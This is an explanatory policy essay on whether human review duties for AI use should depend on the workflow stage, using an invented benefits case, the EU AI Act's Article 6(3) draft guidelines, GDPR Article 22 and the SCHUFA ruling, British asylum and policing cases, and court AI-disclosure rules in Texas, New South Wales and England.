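# Should Oversight Duties Depend on Which Stage of a Workflow an AI Touched?

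## Stages of work, review duties and what triggers them

Organizations that let people use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work often impose a review duty, which is an obligation to check, approve or declare work in which someone used AI. For example, a court may require lawyers to disclose that AI wrote part of a filing, and a hospital may require a doctor to sign an AI-written note before it enters the patient's record. The fact that brings a review duty into force is its trigger. Many rule-makers have chosen the kind of task the AI performed as the trigger, rather than the harm a mistake would do or the mere use of AI. Under such a stage-based rule, using AI to find or condense material may trigger no review duty, but using it to write the text or propose the outcome does.

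Whether that line is sensible depends on where AI errors enter the work and who can notice them. The difficulty appears even in a single case file.

### A file in a benefits office

In this invented case, a 79-year-old woman applies for an allowance that pays for help at home. She qualifies if she needs help to wash, dress or cook on most days and her savings are below a limit. She sends in 38 pages: the application form, a report from her family doctor, a letter from a hospital specialist, a social worker's notes of a home visit and bank statements.

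The officer who handles her claim has an AI assistant built on a large language model, a system that produces text in response to written instructions. The assistant finds the eligibility test and the savings limit in the office's legal database, condenses the 38 pages into one, drafts a letter to the applicant and proposes refusal. The officer reads the summary and the letter, changes a sentence and signs.

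The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits in Nevada. The tool reviews the material from an appeal hearing, looks up the relevant state law and writes a ruling, which a state employee called a referee must sign off. The state has since put the tool into use, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, a hostile column in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll. Other offices use AI for less of the work. Central office staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried Microsoft's assistant Copilot from October 2024 to March 2025, and Civil Service World's *Copilot trial* reports that they saved the most time on searching, writing emails and summarizing.

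### Four stages that run together

The officer's assistant did four kinds of task, and each kind is a stage. Research means finding the rules, facts or earlier cases that bear on the matter. Summarizing means condensing material that somebody already has. Drafting means writing the text that goes into the file or out to the applicant. Deciding means settling the outcome, or proposing one for a person to confirm.

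Dividing work like this predates today's AI. In a classic model of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Drafting doesn't clearly fit any one class, since a refusal letter is partly analysis and partly the act of refusing. They also warned that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, the benefits officer once read 38 pages and now reads one page and a letter.

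People tend to describe their own AI use by task. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), a catalog of uses in several professions, has separate entries for summarizing a patient's history, writing a first draft of legal correspondence and correcting the grammar of a decision-maker's own text. Dividing work this way becomes difficult when a rule needs a firm border between one task and the next.

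Summarizing 38 pages in one means judging what matters to the claim, because most of the material has to be left out. If the test is whether the applicant can dress herself on most days, choosing which sentence about dressing to keep is already close to applying the test. Drafting can similarly influence the decision. A refusal letter sets out the reasons for refusing, in order and in confident prose, so an officer who starts from that letter has the case for refusal ready-made and must work out the case against it without help.

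Even when an AI is used only for research, it can affect the result. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe a tool they built for unemployment claims in Colorado. One component suggests which points in a claim need following up, such as an accusation that a worker fell asleep on a night shift. Another drafts questions to the worker and the employer. The official who rules on the claim picks among the suggestions, edits the questions and makes the decision. But the official relies on the answers, so if the AI leaves out a question and the official doesn't add it, the official rules without that information.

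An AI agent, which carries out several steps by itself using tools and its own earlier results, may do all four tasks in one run. If told to deal with the claim, it would search, read, settle on a result and write the letter, and the officer might see only the letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats such multi-step work as something organizations already deploy at scale. Regulators have noticed the problem. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat linked AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, meaning that it affects the decision's substance and therefore its outcome.

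Many rules also set aside a category for administrative use, meaning AI use that the rule treats as clerical, such as transcription, spelling or formatting. The limits of this category differ from rule to rule, and "admin" can be read broadly or narrowly. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post from the British housing ministry's digital team, presents AI as a way to reduce repetitive admin in homelessness services. Officers in those services gather evidence, assess eligibility, decide what the council owes a person and write that person's housing plan, all on the same cases. A single tool can also be used for both clerical and other work. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that some social workers used their AI transcription tool only to transcribe conversations, while others also had it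 write summaries.

### What a duty can require, and of whom

"Human review" covers obligations that have little in common. Applied to the benefits file, the main ones look like this:

| Duty | What it would mean for the file | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The officer notes on the file, or tells the applicant, that AI helped | Whether anybody checked anything |
| Check | The officer compares the AI's work with something else | How much of it, and against what |
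| Approve | The officer or a senior colleague agrees to the refusal before the letter goes out | Whether that person opened the applicant's papers |
| Keep a record | The office stores the instructions, the summary and the draft | Whether anyone looks at them before a complaint arrives |
| Refrain from using AI | The officer works out the outcome unaided | Whether an AI-written summary may still inform that work |

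Of these, checking can mean the widest range of things. In a final review, a person reads the finished letter or decision, usually without opening the material behind it. In a source check, a person compares the AI's output with the original material it is supposed to report. For the benefits file, a final review means reading two or three pages, while a full source check means reading all 38 again. If a rule only requires the officer to "review" the AI's work, it is unclear which of the two the officer must do.

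Approval also varies in strictness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Only the human in the loop would be sure to see this applicant's letter before she does.

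The user, here the officer, is the obvious person to owe the review duty, but someone else could hold it. With ordinary chatbots, it falls to users almost by default because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, the companies that sell them disclose that the chatbots can make mistakes and recommend checking their answers. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes the person who operates a system from the person whose task is to reduce its risks. A benefits office could give the second job to a colleague who had no part in preparing the file.

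An employer can have duties that no single officer could fulfill, such as testing the assistant on old cases or leaving enough time for checks. The tool's maker can have others. Under *Article 6* of the EU's AI Act, a provider that considers its system exempt from the strictest rules must document that assessment before selling the system, and must also register the system.

Who holds the duty matters because people differ in what they can find out. An officer can compare a summary with the papers behind it, but cannot discover that the tool describes women's needs more mildly than men's across thousands of files. The maker or a large employer could test for that. Parker makes this complaint about social work, where front-line staff take full responsibility for risks that arise further up the chain. Some spend a few minutes checking an AI-written record, and others spend hours.

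### Five ways the file can go wrong

The errors that a review duty is supposed to stop are of several kinds, and they call for different checks.

A fabrication is a statement, quotation or reference that the AI produced and no source supports. Suppose the summary records that the applicant's daughter cooks for her every evening, when none of the 38 pages mentions a daughter. In a more serious, real case, a social worker quoted in Social Work Today found that a transcription tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" in a client who had never talked about it.

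An omission means that something important is missing. For example, the hospital specialist's letter said that the applicant had fallen twice while dressing, but the summary does not mention the letter. The Nevada Independent reports that, in tests, the Nevada tool sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's head says the agency has fixed the fault.

Distortion is harder to spot because the statement has a source in the file. The family doctor wrote that the applicant "can dress herself on good days", but the summary states that she can dress herself. Omission and distortion often occur together. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had AI models summarize English care records in two versions that differed only in the person's sex. For one pair of records, a 2024 model described the man as having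 "poor mobility" and the woman as "independent". Another model from the same year showed no such gap, so the problem lies in particular systems. Invented diagnoses were very rare in the experiment, and Rickman attributed the differences mainly to omissions from the summaries of women's records.

When its source is outdated, the AI can accurately report a rule that is no longer true. The assistant finds last year's savings limit, quotes it word for word and applies it to an applicant whose savings fall between the old limit and the new, higher one. An officer who checks the quotation against its source will find that it matches exactly. A source that was never the right one causes a similar problem. During testing, the Nevada tool sometimes referred to an incorrect state law, another fault that the agency says it has corrected.

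Finally, the AI can make a wrong choice on correct information. The summary accurately states that the applicant needs help on four days out of seven, and the assistant has found the current rule, which includes the words "on most days", but it still proposes refusal. Comparison with the sources won't reveal this error, because every source is right, so someone has to think the question through again.

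The same kind can arise at more than one of the four stages. A made-up fact can first appear in the search results, the summary or the letter itself. The officer's assistant could leave out the specialist's letter when summarizing, or never open it.

### The two assumptions behind a stage-based rule

Suppose the benefits office requires a senior colleague to approve any outcome that AI proposed, but requires no review of AI research or summaries. If the purpose is to prevent errors, this rule assumes that early tasks do little harm and that a later human step will catch their mistakes. Either assumption would be enough if it always held. Rule-makers tend to rely on both, expecting the human step to prevent whatever harm the early tasks might still do.

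Both appear in official form in the European Commission's draft guidelines. Following the AI Act, the guidelines exempt preparatory tasks such as indexing and searching on the ground that their possible impact on the later assessment is "very low". They also exempt a tool that summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits. Part of the reason is that the tool only summarizes. The rest is that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. (The act's rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.)

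This is reasonable, because a search result doesn't change anyone's benefits until someone acts on it. An official who knows the field and is responsible for the result stands between the search and the letter. Reviewing every search would also use up much of the time the AI saves.

The benefits file shows two places where the reasoning could fail. The first is the early tasks. The savings limit came from research, the earliest task, and an outdated limit is enough by itself to get the claim refused. So an early task does little harm only if later steps rely little on its output, and that varies from one search to the next. The second is the human review. Suppose the summary leaves out the specialist's letter and the senior colleague does the final review. The refusal is clearly written and matches the summary in every detail, because the assistant wrote it from the summary. The colleague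 would have to open the 38 pages to learn about the falls. The Commission's example calls for something like that, but the more thoroughly officials do it, the less time they save. In Nevada, the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and human review can add another 10 to 30, which led state senator Skip Daly to doubt the gain.

Some stage-based rules need neither assumption, because they have another aim. A court that bars the use of AI in drafting witness statements may want the witness's own words, which even an error-free AI draft would not provide.

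## Telling preparation from decision in public and automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act draws an unusually detailed distinction between preparing a decision and making it, but it first classifies systems by purpose. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, and a system meant for one of those uses counts as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but the act places extensive duties on their makers, called providers, and on the organizations that use them, called deployers. The act considers the stage of work afterwards, in Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system from these duties if it performs only certain kinds of task. The European Commission calls this exemption the filter in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

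In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change what a system is for, so the maker of a benefits tool can't exempt it just by requiring an official to approve each result. Human involvement counts only as evidence of what task the tool performs, such as polishing a text an official has already finished.

### The four exempt tasks

A system has to meet only one of four conditions. One is that it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates. The Commission also gives the examples of a tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for and one that spots incomplete forms so that the office can send them back. A tool that scores documents, or marks some as "less useful" to the official, does not meet this condition because it makes a value judgment about the material.

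Another condition covers improving the result of human work, but only after a person has completed the activity and reached that result. The AI may make the text clearer, point out contradictions or link each conclusion to its evidence, but it may not produce a materially different result or change anyone's legal or economic position. The benefits officer from the example file could write a refusal and have the assistant tidy the prose. If the assistant drafts the refusal, it doesn't meet this condition, because there is no human result to improve.

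The condition on decision patterns covers tools that look for oddities in past decisions, such as a drift in a teacher's grading. It gives the AI a larger role than the other three conditions do, because the tool's findings can lead someone to reopen a completed decision. The condition therefore requires the human assessment to be complete before the tool runs, and it allows no change without "proper human review". The Commission takes this to mean that the reviewer reconsiders what the original decision-maker considered, along with the tool's findings. This is the only condition in Article 6(3) whose text requires human review.

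The last condition, for preparatory tasks, depends on the stage more than the others do. The task must come before the assessment begins, and whether it qualifies depends on its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. The field doesn't matter, so the same search tool could qualify in both school admissions and asylum cases.

The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly and in light of the act's general requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome. But it also states that harm is not assessed separately, so a system that meets a condition is exempt even though "certain risks might remain". The exemption therefore uses the kind of task as a proxy for the size of the risk.

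To tell preparation from decision, the Commission proposes a test based on the output. General information that supports an official's thinking can be preparatory, while a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case can't. Its example is a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance without analyzing the claim. The test doesn't fit all of the Commission's own examples, though. It also treats a neutral summary of one person's asylum interview as preparatory, and such a summary is as case-specific as an output can be. What the Commission seems to exclude in practice is evaluation, as its examples from asylum and visa work suggest:

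| Tool | Exempt if it only | Not exempt if it |
|---|---|---|
| File organizer | Puts documents into fixed folders | Ranks documents by importance or leaves any out |
| Statement comparison | Highlights word-for-word differences between statements | Labels a difference as a credibility concern |
| Interview summary | Condenses the interview neutrally | Adds something the applicant didn't say, or links the statements to the legal test |
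| Phone search | Lists all the location data on a journey | Uses the data to confirm or challenge the applicant's account |
| Editor for a finished decision | Corrects grammar and terminology | Supplies new legal or factual grounds |

### Profiling and linked systems

A system that performs an exempt task always loses the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a tool would normally fall under the condition on decision patterns, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. Sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, because profiling requires some prediction or judgment. In the benefits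 file, a system could extract the applicant's age and remain exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it estimated whether she exaggerates her needs.

A provider also can't get an exemption by dividing a system into harmless parts. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system calculates how often travelers on different routes overstay their visas, and ordinary software then applies those rates to named travelers and selects some for extra checks. The combination is high-risk even though neither part is on its own. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The benefits assistant as a whole would not be exempt because it proposes refusals, even though its search and summary functions might qualify on their own.

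This improves on a rule that looks at each stage separately. It is less clear what happens when a person links the stages. Suppose the office buys a search tool from one company and a summarizer from another, and the officer pastes the output of both into a decision letter. Each product may qualify for exemption as a separate tool, even though the letter relies on AI output as much as before.

### What an exempt system escapes

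The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. Its written assessment has to cover the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it doesn't involve profiling. The Commission's list of contents for the assessment doesn't include an error rate. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

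If the exemption holds, the act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply to the provider or the deployer. Article 14 would otherwise require the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 would require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The exemption also removes the requirements on accuracy and record-keeping, and the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must carry out before using a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

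An official who receives an exempt summary therefore has no duty under these provisions to check it. Administrative law may still require a properly informed decision, and data protection law still applies. The AI Act's remaining requirements are weaker. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, requires organizations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level. It also lets providers of exempt systems process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to look for certain harmful biases. It doesn't require them to look, so a summarizer with the gender gap that Rickman found could go untested.

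The public register entry for an exempt system also holds less information than the original act required, because the Parliament and Council deleted two items from the registration form to reduce paperwork. One was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. An authority can still request the full assessment, but a claimant who wants to know why a benefits tool was exempt won't find the reasons in the register. For tools used in asylum and policing, the entry isn't public.

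None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the amended act, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one finished standard for high-risk systems.

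The guidelines are also still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and, after an extension, left open for comments until 23 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

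### How a search can settle the outcome

The preparatory condition is weakest when applied to searching. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that gave the benefits officer last year's savings limit would seem a clear case of preparation, because it provided general information about the law and left the evaluation to the officer.

But an error in general information can do more harm than an error about one person. If the summary misreports how often the applicant needs help, the mistake affects one claim, but if the search returns a savings limit that is too low, every applicant whose savings fall between that figure and the correct limit may be refused. The distinction between general and case-specific output identifies which tools evaluate people, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an error could do.

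Proximity to the final decision has a similar flaw. When the officer copies the limit from the search result into the letter, there may be several steps between the search and the signature, but no one checks the figure at any of them.

Searching can also leave out evidence. The Commission recognizes this danger in its filing example, where the tool loses its exemption if it hides or omits documents. But every search omits some material, and most searches rank what they find. A preamble to the act names searching as a preparatory task, while the Commission's asylum guidance treats prioritizing evidence in a live case as material influence. The provider of a tool that ranks passages from an applicant's file could therefore find support for classifying it as either preparatory or materially influential.

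Generative AI adds the possibility of fabrication. The Commission justifies exempting indexing and searching by saying that they "add structure to the inputs" for the later assessment. This describes an index well, because an index may omit a document but doesn't create new content. An AI assistant that answers a question in prose can state a fact found in none of its inputs, and the official still receives the answer as a search result.

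The exemption still has a practical justification, because public offices search constantly and putting every search tool through the full high-risk procedure would cost a great deal for little benefit in most cases. The draft's rules on intended purpose also cover some risky searching. If a provider presents a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, even if a line in the terms of service forbids them. An authority that repurposes a general assistant for a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties. These safeguards help when the whole tool is high-risk, but not when an official's properly exempted search tool is wrong about the law.

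### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law has its own boundary between preparing a decision and making one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent, each with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the safeguards include the right to have a person step in and to contest the decision.

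Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, adding a human who routinely signs off at the end doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. For human involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Cases are harder when the person has that authority but nearly always follows the machine's output.

The Court of Justice considered the line between preparation and decision in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

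The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made that decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

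This test differs from the AI Act's exemption. Under Article 6(3), the provider classifies the system before selling it, according to what the system is meant to do. Under SCHUFA, the status of an output depends on what its recipient does with it, so the same output could be preparation in an office where officials reopen the file and a decision in one where they don't. The SCHUFA test follows the AI's real influence more closely, but it is harder to apply in advance because a provider can't easily know how each customer's staff behave. The Court also set no figure for how much reliance turns an output into a decision.

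The ruling's reach beyond scores is also uncertain. When a bank applies a cut-off to a score, the resulting refusals are easy to count. A summary affects a decision by shaping what the official does and doesn't read, which leaves less of a trace. An applicant could argue that an official who relied entirely on an AI summary drew strongly on it, but SCHUFA concerned a probability value, so it doesn't settle the point.

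Two years before the ruling, Binns and Veale identified five difficulties with such chains of steps in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an analysis of Article 22. First, a process can look human overall even though it decides some cases automatically. If a benefits office's software rejects some claims and sends the rest to officers, most claimants get a human decision, but the people rejected at the start never reach an officer. Second, it can be unclear which step is "the decision". Third, it can be unclear whether a step counts as significant because of what it could do to anyone or only because of what it did to the person complaining. Fourth, an early automated step can rule out outcomes that a later human would have considered. Fifth, focusing on the last step can draw attention away from the earlier ones.

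SCHUFA partly settles which step counts as the decision, since an upstream step can now qualify. Other difficulties remain. In the benefits file, the officer is free to award the allowance, but the summary omits the evidence for doing so. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across many realistic systems. The two approaches partly support that doubt, because the AI Act is clearer in advance, while SCHUFA follows actual reliance more closely.

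The 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission had separately proposed rewording the article, mainly to clarify that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That change wouldn't move the boundary between preparation and decision. Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organization must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The British rules also allow automated decisions more widely than the EU's, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved.

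### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office has tried AI on a task very close to one of the Commission's examples. In a pilot it evaluated in 2025, a language model summarized transcripts of asylum interviews, and a second tool searched the department's information on applicants' home countries and summarized what it found. Officials still decided the claims. The Home Office estimated that the interview summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37.

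It also found that 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. The figure doesn't show how many summaries could have misled somebody, because it combines two faults with different consequences. An official can see that a reference is missing and has to spend longer finding the passage, but an inaccurate sentence looks like any other. At a rate of 9%, a thousand cases would produce about 90 summaries with at least one of these faults.

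An invented case shows how such a fault could reach the decision. An applicant tells the interviewer that the police detained him twice. The AI's summary mentions one detention, but his written statement, elsewhere in the file, mentions two. The official compares the two documents, sees an inconsistency and concludes that the applicant is unreliable. The AI introduced the discrepancy but did not assess credibility, which the Commission would have forbidden an exempt tool to do. In an asylum case, where few other records may exist, a finding that the applicant is unreliable can be enough for a refusal.

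British tools fall outside the AI Act unless their use extends to the EU, but the pilot is a useful test of the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a tool intended to produce neutral summaries is exempt, but one that introduces elements the applicant didn't state is not. This leaves unclear how to classify a tool that is meant to be neutral but sometimes invents things. If a single fabrication disqualified a tool, hardly any language model would qualify, but if only the intention mattered, a tool could qualify however many errors it made. The Commission gives no acceptable error rate, and exempt tools don't have to meet the act's accuracy requirements. A provider could therefore classify its summarizer as neutral without measuring how often it adds things the applicant didn't state.

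Omissions are even harder to classify. A file organizer loses its exemption if it leaves out a document, but a summarizer has to leave out most of the interview to be useful. Its omissions need to be judged by whether they matter to the claim. That requires some knowledge of what the claim depends on, and the draft reserves that judgment for the official.

Removing the faulty summaries was a sensible response in a pilot, but it depended on someone finding them. In everyday use, that would naturally be the official deciding the claim, but the summary saves that official time by reducing the need to read the transcript. The department could instead require a reference for every statement in a summary and have officials check the transcript whenever a refusal relies on one of those statements. This would keep some of the time saved and focus checking where an error could do the most harm. It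 wouldn't catch omissions, because finding those requires someone to read the transcript itself.

### The football match that never happened

In the second British case, the AI was used for research and its output went through several people. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, decided in October 2025 that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv shouldn't attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied on material from West Midlands Police about the risk of disorder. The police listed a match against the London club West Ham among Maccabi's earlier fixtures, but no such match had taken place.

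The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that the force hadn't used AI and the error came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said the match had come from Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The chief inspector of constabulary then found several other inaccuracies in the force's case and criticized it for confirmation bias, saying it had looked for evidence to support a ban it already preferred. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

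The error began as a chatbot's fabrication at the research stage. Someone put it into a police document as intelligence, and the document went to the advisory group to support the ban. The claim gained authority at each step, although nobody had added evidence for it. By the time it reached the group, nothing marked it as a chatbot's output, and the members were relying on the word of a police force. Checking West Ham's past fixtures would have taken a few minutes. This would have been easiest for the person who ran the search, because only that person was sure to know where the match had come from.

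Under a rule modeled on Article 6(3), this use of AI would probably have needed no review, because looking up a club's previous matches is a search for background information and happened well before the decision. The use might not have been on the high-risk list at all, because the ban applied to a whole group of supporters and not to named individuals. In its border examples, the Commission excludes systems that assess a group if everyone in it then receives the same treatment. Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't have helped either, because people made the decision.

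The police relied much more on their account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, so the false match probably didn't decide the ban. The Dutch police disputed parts of that account. Defenders of a stage-based rule could reply that the search did little harm by itself, and that a force looking for reasons to exclude the fans might have found others without AI. But the later human steps failed too, since several people could have caught the error and none did. Even the chief constable didn't know AI was involved when he first answered Parliament's questions, so a note in the file recording where the claim came from would have been useful well after the match at Villa Park.

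## Deciding which AI uses in court papers must be declared

If the police document on Maccabi's fans had stated that its reference to the West Ham match came from a chatbot, later readers would have known what to check. Several courts apply the same idea by requiring lawyers, and sometimes witnesses, to declare that they used AI on a document, so that the judge and the other side know before they rely on it.

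Courts worry that a lawyer may cite a case that a chatbot made up, and that a witness may sign a statement in which AI chose the words. The second is a problem even if every fact in the statement is right. The federal trial court in northern Texas, the Supreme Court of New South Wales and the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, weigh these concerns differently.

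### Three designs

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas has the simplest rule. Its *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024), in force since 3 September 2024, require a party whose brief (its written argument to the judge) was "prepared using generative artificial intelligence" to disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge can then order the party to identify the parts that AI helped prepare. The rule defines generative AI broadly, as a tool that can produce new content in response to a prompt. A party that files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared with such a tool.

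This rule applies regardless of the stage of work at which AI was used. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for one useful precedent has to make the same disclosure as a lawyer who had it write all 20 pages. But whether the rule applies does depend on the type of document. According to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024), a federal judge held that a man representing himself couldn't have broken the rule by using AI on his complaint, the document that sets out a claim.

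The court enforces the rule. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer for not disclosing that he had used AI in opposing a request to decide the case without a trial. The sanction was not for fake citations, as Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) points out. Kinkeade also found a breach of Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they sign, whether or not anyone used AI.

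The Supreme Court of New South Wales restricts generative AI more tightly in evidence than in argument. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each affidavit or statement must disclose that nobody used AI in this way. Experts need the court's permission to use it to draft a report. Lawyers may use it for written submissions, but the author must then verify in the submissions that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The author can't leave that check to another AI tool alone. The note doesn't cover software that only corrects spelling, transcribes or formats.

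The note took effect on 3 February 2025, and the state's District Court adopted it from the same day. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted it from January 2026. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), a university guide, listed the Supreme Court's note as under review in March 2026, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it as under review in May.

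The Civil Justice Council published its final report at the end of October 2026, after setting out its first proposals in February in an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. The final report makes 15 recommendations, none of which is binding until the responsible authorities act on it. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the Council recommended no general declaration of AI use for statements of case, which set out the parties' claims and defenses, or for skeleton arguments, the English counterpart of briefs. A witness of fact, who testifies about events, would have to declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. An expert whose report AI had generated or influenced would have to declare that use in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

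An invented dispute makes the differences easier to see. A homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. Her lawyer uses AI to transcribe an interview with her, find earlier cases, draft the argument and rephrase her witness statement. Her surveyor uses AI to draft part of an expert report.

| Use of AI | Northern Texas | New South Wales | England and Wales (recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the interview | No duty | No duty | No declaration of AI use, if the content remains hers |
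| Finding cases for the argument | Declare it on the brief | Verify every citation | Usual professional duties only |
| Drafting the argument | Declare it on the brief | Verify every citation | Usual professional duties only |
| Rephrasing her statement | No duty, unless it is part of a brief | Forbidden | She can't sign the declaration if AI influenced the content |
| Drafting the surveyor's report | No duty, unless it is part of a brief | Court's permission needed | The surveyor declares and explains it |

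Only the New South Wales rule requires a specific source check that could catch a precedent the AI invented. From the Texas disclosure, the judge learns that the brief may contain such a case, but the lawyer may not have opened any of the cases cited. Some American judges require both disclosure and source checks. In May 2025 Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania ordered anyone who uses generative AI on a filing to identify the tool and the AI-written portions, and to certify that every citation has been verified.

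### Why a lawyer's name was thought enough for argument

The Council's working group began with the duties English lawyers already have, including the duty not to mislead the court. A lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaches that duty, whichever tool produced the case. The court's sanctions range from public criticism to a referral to the police. In its interim report, the group concluded that a document needed no further rule if it named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. This argument for naming a person applies well beyond the courts.

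The group also had practical reasons. AI is increasingly built into legal software, so lawyers may soon find it hard to tell when they have used it. The group feared that a declaration would raise more questions for the court and add to delays, and that naming the AI tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool. Many in the profession agreed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Council found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were sufficient for argument, in an update published on 30 June 2026.

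Naming the responsible lawyer helps the court punish them once someone has found a false citation, but it doesn't help anyone find one. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court decided in June 2025, the claimant's side cited 45 cases, 18 of which didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself using AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The errors entered at the research stage, and the solicitor could have caught them by looking up the cases. A declaration might have made things worse, because the solicitor could truthfully have said that he hadn't used AI, and that might have reassured the judge. His professional duty already required him to check every citation, regardless of who had found it.

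The working group agreed to leave out administrative uses but split over legal research tools whose results end up in a skeleton argument. The interim report doesn't give either side's reasons, though each has a plausible case. Lawyers have searched databases for decades without declaring it, and if they had to declare every search, the same sentence would soon appear on every document. But a research tool can now answer in finished prose, which a lawyer can paste into the argument. The interim report puts identifying sources and generating legal argument together in its list of uses that a declaration might cover. The group avoided having to separate the two by requiring no declaration for argument at all.

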